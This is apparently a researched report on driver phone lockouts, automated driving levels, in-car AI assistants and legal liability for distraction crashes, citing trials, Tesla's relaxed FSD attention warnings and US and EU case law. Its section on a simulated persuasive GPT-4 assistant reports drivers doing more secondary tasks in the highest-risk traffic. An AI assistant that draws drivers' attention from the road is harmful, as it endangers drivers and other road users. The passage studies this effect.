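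In the insurance trial by Delgado and colleagues, 29% of participants said at the start that they used an automatic driving mode. The researchers sent all iPhone users, including those in the control group, three messages suggesting they use this mode. They found no evidence that the trial's incentives worked better for iPhone users than for Android users, who didn't get the messages. This comparison tests the messages only indirectly, but it gives no reason to expect much from them.

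Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research in which iPhone users who had the mode used it on only a quarter of their drives. If a fifth of owners use it on a quarter of their trips, it covers about 5% of trips. Those may not be the trips that need it most, because current users in the survey reported less distracted driving than other people did.

Turning lockouts on by default could change this. Most drivers in an IIHS survey described by AutoInformed supported driving modes that turn on automatically without an opt-in. *Pilot randomised control trial of default technology configurations to block cellphone use*, by Delgado, Huang and colleagues, tested this approach on 32 teenagers who admitted to texting while driving. In the group whose phones blocked use unless they opted out, phone use other than calls fell by about 2 minutes per hour of driving, relative to a group that was only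 monitored. The average for all the teenagers had been about 6 minutes per hour. The reduction is large, but each group had only eight people, and the plausible range is from almost nothing to 4 minutes.

### Trials of phone blocking

The largest completed trial with results involved 274 newly licensed teenagers in Minnesota. According to *Teenage Driver Cellular Phone Use*, the researchers divided 18 communities into three matched sets and followed the drivers for a year. A control group of 92 had software that only recorded phone use. Another 92 had software that blocked calls, texts and other apps in the car, and 90 had the same software plus reports to their parents. *Are cellular phone blocking applications effective for novice teen drivers?* (2015) reports that both blocked groups made significantly fewer calls and sent fewer texts per mile than the control group.

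This is good evidence that blocking a phone reduces use of that phone, but weaker evidence that it reduces distraction, because the software couldn't record what the teenagers did on someone else's phone. In the group with reports to parents, 17 teenagers (about 19%, if all 90 answered) said they borrowed a phone at the wheel more than once a month. The trial therefore overstates the benefit by an unknown amount.

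A smaller trial found that blocking worked better than a camera. HealthDay's *PAS* (2015) describes 29 drivers aged 15 to 18 in three groups. One group drove as usual, and another had a camera that recorded risky driving. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that phone use and high-risk driving fell in the groups with technology, and that distraction fell most among drivers with a blocking program. No family disabled the technology in six months. However, each group had only about ten drivers, so one or two unusual drivers could have changed the result.

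Phone blocking suits adults who drive for work because their employers can require it. SA Power Networks, an electricity company in South Australia, had 104 of its fleet drivers try one of two blocking products. Most said the blocking wasn't reliable, but most also thought it was an effective way to prevent phone use. These answers come from questionnaires, so they are better evidence of whether employees would tolerate a lock than of whether it would change their behavior.

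Anderson and colleagues tested the driving modes already on people's phones. They recorded 26 drivers aged 18 to 24, most of them with iPhones, using cameras in their cars. After five weeks, the researchers explained the driving mode, set it to turn on automatically, and recorded for another five weeks. The share of randomly chosen 20-second clips with any phone task fell from 26% to 16%. Using a model, the researchers estimated that the odds of a phone task fell by 41%.

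That result comes from only 216 clips, about 45 of which showed phone use, so the true drop in the odds could be between 8% and 62%. The study had no control group, and the drivers knew it was about phone use. The researchers didn't record whether the mode was on, but drivers said they used it on 81% of trips in the later weeks, up from 4%.

The other results are less encouraging. Tasks that involved looking at and handling the phone didn't fall significantly, and the odds of tapping the screen rose by 5%. Anderson and colleagues suggest that iPhone users were tapping to clear the "not driving" prompt, in which case a weak lock can add a small distraction. But the 5% increase probably matters less than it seems to, because total taps fell slightly, from 3,767 to 3,684. The model appears to compare taps with other recorded phone events, such as picking up the phone, so taps may have become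 a larger share of phone use without becoming more frequent.

### Feedback and money instead of locks

Feedback and payments can also reduce phone use, without the risk of locking out a passenger by mistake. Delgado and colleagues randomly assigned 2,020 insurance customers to six groups for seven weeks. Before the trial, the typical customer handled a phone for 216 seconds per hour of driving. Neither weekly feedback nor a payment of up to $50 at the end had a significant effect alone, but together they cut handheld use by 15% compared with the control group. The largest cut, 21%, came from splitting the same $50 into weekly amounts that customers would lose if they used their phones too much, and doubling the money didn't improve on that.

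The benefit disappeared when the payments stopped, and the heaviest quarter of phone users, whom a lockout would ideally reach, didn't improve at all. All participants had volunteered, and only about one in eight of the customers invited did so.

*A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (Ebert, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer-lasting change in another trial, which involved 1,653 customers. The researchers gave some of them a phone mount, tips and weekly goals, and had them compete with other drivers. Handheld use fell by 20.5% compared with a control group that received only safety information, or by 27.6% when the researchers added money. Both reductions lasted through the 25 to 65 days of monitoring after the programme ended. Pediatrics Nationwide's *Technology and Parent Engagement Reduce Risky Driving in Teens With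 Traffic Violations* (2026) describes a similar approach for teenagers, with in-car feedback and communication training for some parents.

These trials are larger and better designed than most of the blocking trials, but they don't show that incentives work better than locks, because none compared the two directly. An insurer could also combine the two by rewarding customers for leaving a driving mode on. Respondents in Anderson's survey said that insurance discounts, among other things, would make them more likely to use one.

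### Why nobody has shown an effect on crashes

None of these trials shows that a lockout prevents crashes, because crashes are too rare for studies of this size to detect an effect. In the survey for the Delgado trial, 1,922 customers reported roughly 1,000 crashes over five years, or about one per driver every ten years. At that rate, a group of 400 drivers would have about 20 crashes in six months. If a lockout prevented one crash in ten, the group would have about 18, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

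This is close to the size of the most ambitious trial under way. In *Randomized Trial on Mobile Technology and Young Drivers' Cellphone Use*, Zhu plans to assign 1,200 drivers aged 18 to 24 to three groups for six months to test a commercial blocking app and the phone's own driving mode. A public listing showed the trial still recruiting in May 2026. The researchers will also count high-risk driving events, which are much more common than crashes. NIH's grant summary, *Randomized trial on mobile technology to reduce young drivers’ cellphone use*, calls research on whether these tools work "sparse".

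High-risk driving events are an imperfect substitute for crashes. Delgado and colleagues found less handheld phone use but no change in hard braking or hard acceleration. The reduction in phone use may have been too small to affect either, or hard braking may be a poor measure of distraction, since a driver who never sees a hazard doesn't brake for it.

Crash records could in principle show whether lockouts still work for millions of drivers, but police often don't find out about phone use. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* compares the reports with data from drivers' phones. In the last 30 seconds before impact, the phone's screen was unlocked but untouched about as often as the driver was using it. Navigation may explain many of those cases, but nearly a quarter of the drivers in a separate IIHS survey admitted to watching a video on a phone while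 driving. If insurers also recorded whether a driving mode was on, researchers could compare crash rates with and without it, although they would have to account for careful drivers being more likely to use one.

### Do locks push drivers to handheld phones?

Carmakers warn that a locked dashboard sends drivers to their phones. The teenagers in Minnesota borrowed phones, which lends this some support, but they were switching from one phone to another rather than from a dashboard to a phone. No trial seems to have measured how many drivers pick up a phone because the car has locked a feature.

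Whether switching cancels out the benefit depends on how many people switch and what they switch to. Let d be the share of blocked uses that move to another device, and let r be how many times as dangerous the replacement is as the original. If the other drivers simply wait, the danger that remains is d × r times the original danger. A lock therefore reduces the danger as long as

d × r < 1

A driver whose phone blocks texting can text on someone else's phone, which is about equally dangerous, so the lock helps unless every blocked text moves to another phone. If a fifth of them did, the lock would still remove about four fifths of the danger. The objection that drivers will switch phones is therefore weak against locks on text, typing and video.

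The objection that lockouts push drivers to their phones is much stronger against locks on speech. Suppose a lock stops the car from reading new emails aloud, and reading them on a handheld phone is ten times as dangerous as hearing them. The lock does more harm than good if more than one driver in ten picks up the phone. The factor of ten is invented, but the naturalistic driving studies suggest the true figure could well be higher.

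A lock on the phone would make switching harder, because the driver would need a second phone or would have to falsely declare that they aren't driving. But the phone's driving mode may currently be on for only about one trip in twenty.

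## Should more be allowed when the car is steering itself?

At Level 2, where the driver still has to watch the road, no good evidence supports relaxing a lockout on text. At Level 3 the driver may look away, so the system can allow much more, as long as the full lockout comes back on before the driver has to take over.

### One trip, several duties

Suppose a driver asks the assistant to go through new emails at the start of a commute. The driver steers in town, then supervises while a Level 2 system steers on the motorway. When traffic slows to a crawl, a Level 3 system drives until the jam clears. Short spoken summaries would suit the first two stretches. In the jam, the car could show the full emails on its screen, but it would have to remove them within moments once the traffic sped up.

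The gear selector stays in Drive no matter which driving system is active, so the lockout also has to detect the active system. A phone or pair of glasses that doesn't get this information from the car can't distinguish a driver who may read from one who must supervise the driving.

### What Tesla relaxed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. At the company's annual meeting in November 2025, Elon Musk said Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while using it, and promised to look at the safety statistics first. A month later, someone on X asked whether version 14.2.1 allowed texting, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*).

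Texting while driving was still illegal in every state except Montana. Tesla also tells drivers in the Model Y manual not to use handheld devices with its Autopilot features and warns that the touchscreen will display a reminder if the cabin camera detects one.

Tesla seems to have relaxed its attention warnings rather than unlocked a texting function, since drivers text on their own phones. Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive* explains that the camera tracks the driver's eyes and the car warns drivers who look at a phone for too long. If the driver keeps looking down, FSD can switch off and record a "strike", and five strikes suspend the driver's access to it. Electrek inferred that Tesla had loosened these limits in some situations, probably in stop-and-go traffic and at red lights, but Musk's one-line answer gave no thresholds.

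The strikes are a kind of lockout, but they disable the automation, not the phone. They still give drivers an incentive to put the phone down, and looser warnings weaken that incentive.

Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.2.1 texting and driving* describes a writer's test of the new version on three roads. On a nearly empty local road and in moderate traffic, he looked at his phone for about five seconds at a time, glanced up, and looked down again, and the car gave no warning. It did warn him on a busy highway, where he felt comfortable looking down for longer. He recalled that older versions had warned him for looking out of the window for about as long.

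The result fits Musk's description, but it comes from one driver in one car, with attempts of a minute at most and no side-by-side test of the old software. The highway warning may have come from the longer looks rather than the traffic. Still, five seconds is two and a half times NHTSA's two-second threshold for a long glance, and a car at 45 mph covers 330 feet in those five seconds.

FSD has made some of its known mistakes at red lights, even though they may seem the safest place to relax the warnings. NHTSA was already investigating reports of cars running red lights or entering the wrong lane with FSD on. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), dated the day before Musk's answer, counted 62 complaints. For each crash, the agency asked Tesla how the system had classified the driver's attention and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. If Tesla's answers are complete,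 they could help show how much supervision matters.

### What has happened since

NHTSA had objected to a related idea before the texting announcement. In an email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects investigations, questioned a feature that would recommend FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. She worried that it would encourage overreliance and imply that the car could drive safely without continuous monitoring. She also cited Tesla's public statements from August 2025 about reducing the need for driver attention.

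Tesla reportedly went ahead with such messages. A statement from Representative Krishnamoorthi, published by Capitol Releases, quotes one as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". This is close to the opposite of a lockout, because the car offers a system that needs supervision to a driver who may be unfit to supervise it.

By August 2026, some Tesla owners were posting videos of themselves gaming or answering emails on a laptop while FSD drove (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*).

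European regulators have approved FSD as a supervised system. The Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026 after 18 months of work and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. Dutch drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before using it. Five other EU countries accepted the Dutch approval without testing the system themselves. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly the Dutch authority tested the attention warnings.

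In late November 2026, Tesla's FSD still required the driver to watch the road (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). Until an unsupervised version arrives, a driver who texts while using FSD is neglecting a duty that Tesla itself imposes. Tesla has promised that version in customers' cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). If it arrives and works, there will be little reason to lock email wherever the car can drive without supervision.

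### What the rules allow at Level 3

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, lets the car offer activities unrelated to driving on its built-in displays while the system is on. The car must suspend them as soon as it requests a takeover or the system switches off. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins an emergency manoeuvre to stop.

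The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. If it detects too few signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate movement, it must warn the driver. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. A driver may therefore read emails but not sleep.

This would work well for emails on the dashboard, but it leaves two gaps. The car can't blank a phone in the driver's hand unless the two are linked. The suspension rule covers displays but not speech, so an assistant could keep reading an email aloud during the takeover alarm. Carmakers could close the second gap by stopping the assistant whenever the car requests a takeover.

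National law determines what the driver may do. Since 2017, German law has let drivers turn away from the traffic while a Level 3 system is driving. They must stay alert enough to take over immediately when the system requests it or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024.

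Britain changed its Highway Code in 2022 to let the driver of an approved self-driving car watch the built-in screen, but not use a handheld phone. One reason to treat them differently, even when both show the same email, is that the car can switch off its own screen but not the phone.

In the United States, texting bans are state laws. Electrek argued that Tesla would have to accept liability and reach at least Level 3 before it could legally allow texting. Even that might not be enough, because a state's ban still applies to a Level 3 driver unless the law makes an exception.

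### How quickly drivers can take over

Whether Level 3 drivers should read emails depends partly on how quickly they can return to driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took longer to respond when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. This supports the British distinction, since a driver reading the dashboard at least has free hands.

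After touching the wheel, the driver still has to work out where the other cars are and what to do. Electrek cites research that people need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after an automated system hands back control. At 65 mph, a car travels roughly 480 to 760 feet in that time. The time estimate is second-hand and surely varies with the situation, but if it is about right, a slow driver would have only two of the UN rule's ten seconds left.

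A Level 2 driver may get no warning, because the system may not detect its mistake. Allowing email when a driver has ten seconds to put it down therefore doesn't justify allowing it at Level 2.

Earlier warnings could help at Level 3. Inoshita cites a 2019 study by Lu and colleagues in which the car first alerted drivers to watch the road, then requested a takeover only if necessary. Similarly, when the car detects that a traffic jam is clearing, an assistant could save the driver's half-written reply and mention the traffic before the car formally requests a takeover.

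### Can conversation keep a driver alert?

Locking everything during automated driving can make drivers bored and sleepy because they have nothing to do. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found signs of fatigue after only 15 minutes of automated driving.

They tested a possible remedy with 40 people in a Level 3 prototype on a closed track, with a safety driver alongside. After half an hour of more varied driving, each participant sat through seven dull three-minute laps at up to 50 km/h. On the sixth lap, an assistant based on GPT-4 talked with 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation.

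Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9. The average rose from 3.15 before the drive to 4.29 shortly before the conversation, with no significant difference between the groups. After the conversation, those who had talked to the assistant felt less sleepy than before, and significantly less sleepy than the others.

That is encouraging, but the participants were only mildly sleepy to begin with, and they gave the final rating about a minute after the conversation ended. Cockram and colleagues don't know how long the effect lasts. The last lap included a takeover, but they left it out of the paper, so the study doesn't show whether talking made anyone better at resuming control. Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitoring systems, helped fund the work.

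The comparison group wasn't allowed to use phones or the car's console, so the study compares a short conversation with doing nothing, not with reading emails. The assistant also talked mainly about the surroundings and had instructions to stop if it became a distraction. One participant who wanted to discuss US politics found that the assistant kept returning to the drive. An assistant working through an inbox would instead draw attention away from the road.

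Earlier simulator work by Mahajan and colleagues, which Cockram and colleagues summarise, does include takeovers. During a 30-minute Level 3 drive, a voice assistant played recorded hazard alerts, reminders and general conversation every three minutes. Drivers reported less sleepiness, and in the follow-up study, those with the assistant were 39% more likely to take over successfully. This is the best evidence here that speech can help with the takeover itself, though drivers in a simulator face no real risk of crashing.

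The benefit may also depend on the driver. Some participants in the track study were already alert because they distrusted the car, and found the assistant distracting. A driver monitoring camera could help the assistant choose when to speak, if the camera is reliable enough.

### Can an assistant persuade drivers to stop?

A language model could also ask drivers to put a task aside instead of locking it. *Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated Level 3 car. The study analysed data from 36 people who drove for 20 minutes with ordinary spoken warnings and 20 minutes with a GPT-4 assistant that combined spoken advice with a cartoon face on the screen. Drivers could read tweets, type a short message, drink water, or fetch something from the back seat.

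The assistant used information about the road and the driver's eye movements to decide when to speak. Xiang's group had told it to be brief and casual, to advise rather than order, and not to emphasise bad consequences. The table gives the average number of secondary tasks in each five-minute section.

| Section of road | Ordinary warnings | Persuasive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk: clear weather, light traffic | 6.31 | 4.51 |
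| Low risk: rain, slippery road | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium risk: construction, single lane | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High risk: evening, heavy traffic | 1.66 | 3.11 |

Drivers did about 19% fewer tasks overall with the assistant, but 87% more in the most dangerous section. Xiang and colleagues describe the tool as effective and note that it made drivers' behaviour more even across levels of risk. That evenness is a safety problem, because drivers with ordinary warnings already gave up most tasks in heavy traffic, when doing so matters most.

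One possible reason is that drivers relied on the assistant to tell them when to stop. Its gentle tone may also have made the danger seem smaller. The paper describes the two drives in the same order and doesn't mention varying it, so practice or boredom could also have affected the results. The researchers counted tasks but didn't measure takeovers, so the results don't show whether either version was safer.

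A lock would suit the high-risk section better, because it doesn't depend on whether the driver finds the advice convincing. Persuasion may still help with things a lock can't control, such as the driver reaching into the back seat.

### Loosening the rules by measured risk

The case for Tesla's approach is that a restriction should depend on the danger, which depends partly on how well the car drives. If cars crash less often with FSD than without it, a glance at a phone may also be less dangerous with FSD. Strict warnings can also backfire, because an annoyed driver could switch FSD off, text while steering by hand, and then switch it on again.

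This argument needs trustworthy measurements. Tesla's leaders have described FSD as up to ten times safer than a human driver. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal list several problems with the company's figures:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
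- It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- Its cars report crashes automatically, so a crash that destroys the communication equipment may go uncounted.

All four would tend to make FSD look safer than it is, so the size of its advantage is unknown. They don't prove that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

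Even perfect statistics on Tesla's current crash rate would reflect only the combined performance of the software and a supervising driver. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS told Rogelberg that safety assessments no longer apply once a company changes how the technology supports the driver.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that FSD makes 20 mistakes per million miles that will each cause a crash unless the driver intervenes. An attentive driver catches 19, leaving one crash, while a driver who is texting catches only 15, leaving five. If Tesla sees that attentive drivers have one crash per million miles and decides that texting is safe, the rate will rise fivefold among drivers who text. Even if an update halves the mistakes, the texting driver will still have 2.5 crashes per million miles, more than the attentive driver had before the update.

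Many FSD drivers are already inattentive some of the time, so the real data mix attentive and inattentive driving. Tesla could separate the two, because its cars record where the driver is looking. It would need to publish how often drivers who are looking at a phone fail to correct the system's mistakes in comparable traffic, and let outsiders check the result.

The phrase "context of surrounding traffic" also leaves out the driver. Tesla has promoted FSD to older people as a way to keep their independence. Brian White, an injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said that slow reactions or poor eyesight make someone "a poor backup for the software". A threshold that is safe for a 30-year-old with quick reactions may not be safe for an 87-year-old on the same road.

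### Keeping the rules fixed until the duty ends

The alternative is to keep text locked until the driver no longer has to supervise the car. This rule is easy to explain and to enforce in code, since the car only has to check whether a Level 3 system is active. It also prevents a carmaker from letting drivers pay less attention while still leaving them responsible.

The main drawback of keeping the lockout on while the car steers itself is that it will sometimes block a harmless glance, for example in a long traffic jam with a good Level 2 system. The lockout also does nothing about boredom, which may get worse as the systems improve. Electrek calculates that a driver who goes 2,000 miles without having to intervene has watched the car drive itself for 30 to 40 hours. Few people can stay attentive for that long, whatever is on the screen.

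The fixed rule is better for text on current evidence. A driver can read a delayed email later, but if they miss a mistake by the car, it may cause a crash within seconds. The rule for speech should be more flexible, especially as speech may help a bored driver. The table shows how this applies to the email request.

| Who is driving | Emails on the car's screen | Emails by voice |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Locked | Short summaries and brief replies |
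| A Level 2 system, with the driver supervising | Locked | The same, with pauses when traffic gets difficult |
| A Level 3 system | Available, including typing where the law allows it | Available |
| A Level 3 system that has requested a takeover | Removed at once, with any draft saved | Stopped at once |

After the driver takes over, the car should wait briefly before offering even a spoken summary, because the driver may be holding the wheel before understanding the traffic. No study here establishes how long that wait should be.

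## Who is liable when a lockout is missing, fails or is bypassed?

The driver is usually liable, and US suits against Apple for leaving out a driving lockout have failed. Companies face more legal risk when their product encourages dangerous driving or when the car was doing part of the driving. A new EU directive will make claims against companies easier.

No published court decision seems to have dealt with a crash blamed on a conversational AI assistant in a car or smart glasses. The closest cases concern phones, a photo filter and Tesla's Autopilot, so applying them to assistants involves some guesswork.

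### Why injured people sue the maker

Suppose an assistant shows an email on the dashboard while the car is moving at 65 mph, and the driver reads it and hits a stopped car. The police can fine the driver, and the people in the other car can sue the driver for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The driver's insurer then pays, but only up to the policy limit. Many US states require as little as $25,000 of coverage per injured person, far less than a serious injury costs, so lawyers look for a defendant with more money.

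To win against the maker, the injured people generally have to establish three things:

- **Duty.** The maker owed them reasonable care when it designed the product.
- **Defect.** The design was unreasonably dangerous, usually because a safer one was practical and its benefits outweighed its costs.
- **Causation.** The crash wouldn't have happened without the defect, and the link between them is close enough to justify making the maker pay. Lawyers call the second part proximate cause.

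Some claims rest on strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. The plaintiff still has to prove defect and causation.

### Two claims against Apple

On Christmas Eve 2014, the Modisette family's car was stopped on a Texas interstate because of police activity when Garrett Wilhelm drove into it at highway speed. He was using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, on an iPhone 6 Plus. Five-year-old Moriah Modisette died, and her parents and sister were badly hurt. Police found the phone with FaceTime still running.

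The family sued Apple for not locking FaceTime at driving speed. Apple had applied for a patent on a lockout for drivers' handheld devices in December 2008 and received it in April 2014, five months before it released the phone. The family argued that Apple therefore knew about the danger and already had a way to reduce it.

The California Court of Appeal dismissed *Modisette v. Apple Inc* (2018) before trial. It accepted that such crashes were foreseeable, but ruled that Apple owed the family no duty, for two reasons. First, Apple had only made the video call possible, much as the maker of a map, a radio or a cup of coffee makes a distraction possible. "Nothing that Apple did induced Wilhelm's reckless driving," the court wrote. Second, such a duty might force phone makers to block things California lets drivers do, such as making hands-free calls or tapping a mounted phone once.

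The strict liability claim didn't require a duty, but it failed on proximate cause. The judges accepted that the crash would not have happened if the phone had locked FaceTime, but pointed out that it also would not have happened without the police activity that stopped the traffic.

The first reason is stronger than the second. The family's complaint was about a video app, and a lock on video alone would not have affected hands-free calls. The judges worried that the principle could apply to any phone function a maker was able to disable.

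Four days later, a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim. In April 2013, Ashley Kubiak looked down at a text on an iPhone 5 while driving a pickup truck and hit another vehicle. The crash killed two adults and left a child paraplegic. A court convicted Kubiak of criminally negligent homicide.

The victims' representatives relied on the same patent, in which Apple had called it "doubtful that law enforcement will have any significant effect" on texting while driving. They also argued that an incoming text triggers an automatic, "neurobiological" compulsion to respond. In *Meador v. Apple, Incorporated*, Judge Higginson (2018) applied Texas law, which requires a cause to be a substantial factor that ordinary people would hold responsible. No court had accepted the compulsion theory, and Higginson held that a federal court shouldn't extend state law that far.

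Higginson thought the closest analogy was a bar's liability for serving a drunk customer, and left Texas to decide whether to treat phones similarly. But state courts may rarely get the chance, according to a footnote in the opinion, because a company like Apple can usually move a suit filed outside its home state to federal court, where judges avoid new theories of state law. This could also slow the development of law on AI assistants.

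### Two claims against Snap

Snapchat, a photo-sharing app made by Snap, used to have a speed filter that printed the user's current speed on a picture. In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 mph and hit a tree, minutes after the front passenger had used the filter.

Two of the families alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for a picture taken at 100 mph or more, and that Snap knew this from news articles, a petition, at least three crashes and an earlier lawsuit. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving but had not disabled it at dangerous speeds.

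Snap relied on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for publishing what other people post. Judge Wardlaw (2021), in *Lemmon v. Snap*, rejected that defence because the families were suing over the design of the filter and the reward system, not over anyone's picture. The case went back to a trial court, which let it continue in March 2022. That court found there was "realistically no purpose" for the filter except to encourage fast driving, according to Goldman, in *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?*

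Wardlaw's reasoning also matters for an assistant that reads emails aloud. Other people wrote the emails, but an injured pedestrian's claim would be that the assistant read them to someone driving at 65 mph. That claim is about the assistant's design, so Section 230 probably wouldn't block it.

The other crash happened in Georgia in September 2015, when Christal McGee hit Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 mph. She had told her passengers that she was trying to reach 100 mph for a Snapchat post. Two Georgia courts ruled that Snap owed Maynard no duty, but the Georgia Supreme Court reversed them in 2022. Justice Colvin wrote in *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* that a maker must take reasonable care to reduce every reasonably foreseeable risk from its design, including risks from someone else's deliberate and illegal misuse.

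When *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc* returned to the lower appeals court, Judge Doyle (2023) explained that a driver's wrongdoing doesn't break the causal link between a product's design and a crash if the maker could have foreseen that wrongdoing.

In June 2021, six weeks after Wardlaw's ruling, Snap announced that it was removing the filter. A spokeswoman told NPR (2021) that Snapchat users barely used it. A Georgia judge later sent Maynard's case to a jury to decide whether the filter influenced McGee's driving and whether Snap could have foreseen the danger. WSB-TV reported that the trial was scheduled to begin on November 2, 2026. In every appeal, the judges assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so none of the appeal rulings establishes that the filter caused a crash.

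### Is an assistant more like a phone or a speed filter?

The two pairs of cases differ mainly in whether the product encouraged dangerous driving. A phone has many uses that don't involve driving, and Apple gave nobody a reason to make video calls at the wheel. The speed filter was dull at walking pace and became more exciting as the car went faster.

State law doesn't fully explain the difference. In a part of the opinion that didn't win a majority, Colvin argued that a court applying Georgia law could also have dismissed the Modisettes' claim, based on causation instead of duty.

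An assistant that answers when the driver speaks to it is more like a phone than like the speed filter. It would be more like the speed filter if it offered to open new emails at 65 mph or rewarded people for talking to it every day. Designs in which the assistant starts conversations or tries to prolong them therefore carry the most legal risk.

Unlike phones, assistants are promoted for use while driving, so Google would struggle to argue that it didn't expect drivers to talk to Gemini in Android Auto. But foreseeability wasn't enough for liability in *Modisette*, or in the earlier *Durkee v. C.H. Robinson Worldwide* (2011), even though the product in *Durkee*, a texting system installed in trucks, was built for vehicles. The federal court in North Carolina refused to require a design that blocked texts unless the truck had stopped, partly because it reasoned that such a rule would keep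 every potentially distracting product off the market. Colvin found that argument unpersuasive, since the plaintiff would still have to prove defect and causation.

### The Tesla verdict

In the best-known recent case, a jury put a third of the blame on the carmaker even though the driver was distracted by his phone. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Electrek reports that the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

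McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, according to CBT News. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which is Tesla's third of a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million even though it bore only a third of the fault.

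The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Like the claim against Snap, this was a claim about encouragement. The plaintiffs didn't argue that anyone should have locked the phone, and a lockout would not have helped, because McGee was reaching for the phone rather than using it. The jury probably also found it easier to blame a system that was steering the car than a phone that was in it.

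Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief asking the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A ruling on such a duty could matter for lockouts because few carmakers have anything like a standard lockout for assistants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) challenged the punitive damages. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is from July.

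Tesla has settled at least four other wrongful-death suits since the verdict (Electrek, 2026), but settlements don't establish what the law requires.

### When distraction becomes a safety defect

NHTSA can act without a lawsuit. US law requires carmakers to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of crashes, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the company refuses. Such an order is binding even though the agency's driver-distraction guidelines are voluntary.

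The Passenger Play investigation shows how NHTSA might use the power against a distracting feature. NHTSA knew of no crashes, but it asked Tesla to disable the games in moving cars. Tesla's software update reached 97% of the affected cars within about a month. The agency noted that other carmakers had recalled vehicles to fix faulty video locks, and took this as evidence that the industry accepts that distraction can sometimes be a safety defect.

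However, NHTSA never ruled that Passenger Play was defective. It closed the case because Tesla had removed the feature, and said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed. The recalls it mentioned involved locks that had stopped working, and a broken lock is easier to call a defect than the lack of one.

NHTSA's power to order recalls covers vehicles and their equipment, but it is much less clear that it extends to phones or smart glasses, since people buy them mostly for other purposes. A recall doesn't compensate anyone, though an injured person could use NHTSA's findings to support a lawsuit.

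### The new EU rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a company, because directives bind governments. The courts would have to apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

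The directive treats software as a product, including AI assistants that run in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, and the directive's introductory text extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its example is a machine operator who loses concentration.

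A driver who glances at an email that pops up on the dashboard fits that example quite well, but a driver who props up a phone to watch a film fits it badly, because doing so is deliberate and illegal. Courts will have to decide where most uses of an assistant fall between the two.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Ignoring the voluntary European Statement of Principles wouldn't trigger this presumption, but leaving out the distraction warning that EU law requires in new cars could.

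Injured people in Europe will often not need to sue a maker, because the driver's insurer normally pays first. Drivers must have insurance that covers injuries to others, with minimum amounts above €1 million. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker, and the directive improves its chances.

### Four ways it can go wrong

The table gives the likely result if someone other than the driver is hurt or, in the last row, if a locked phone delays help. The EU column gives the likely result if the new directive applies.

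| What happened | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in the EU | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
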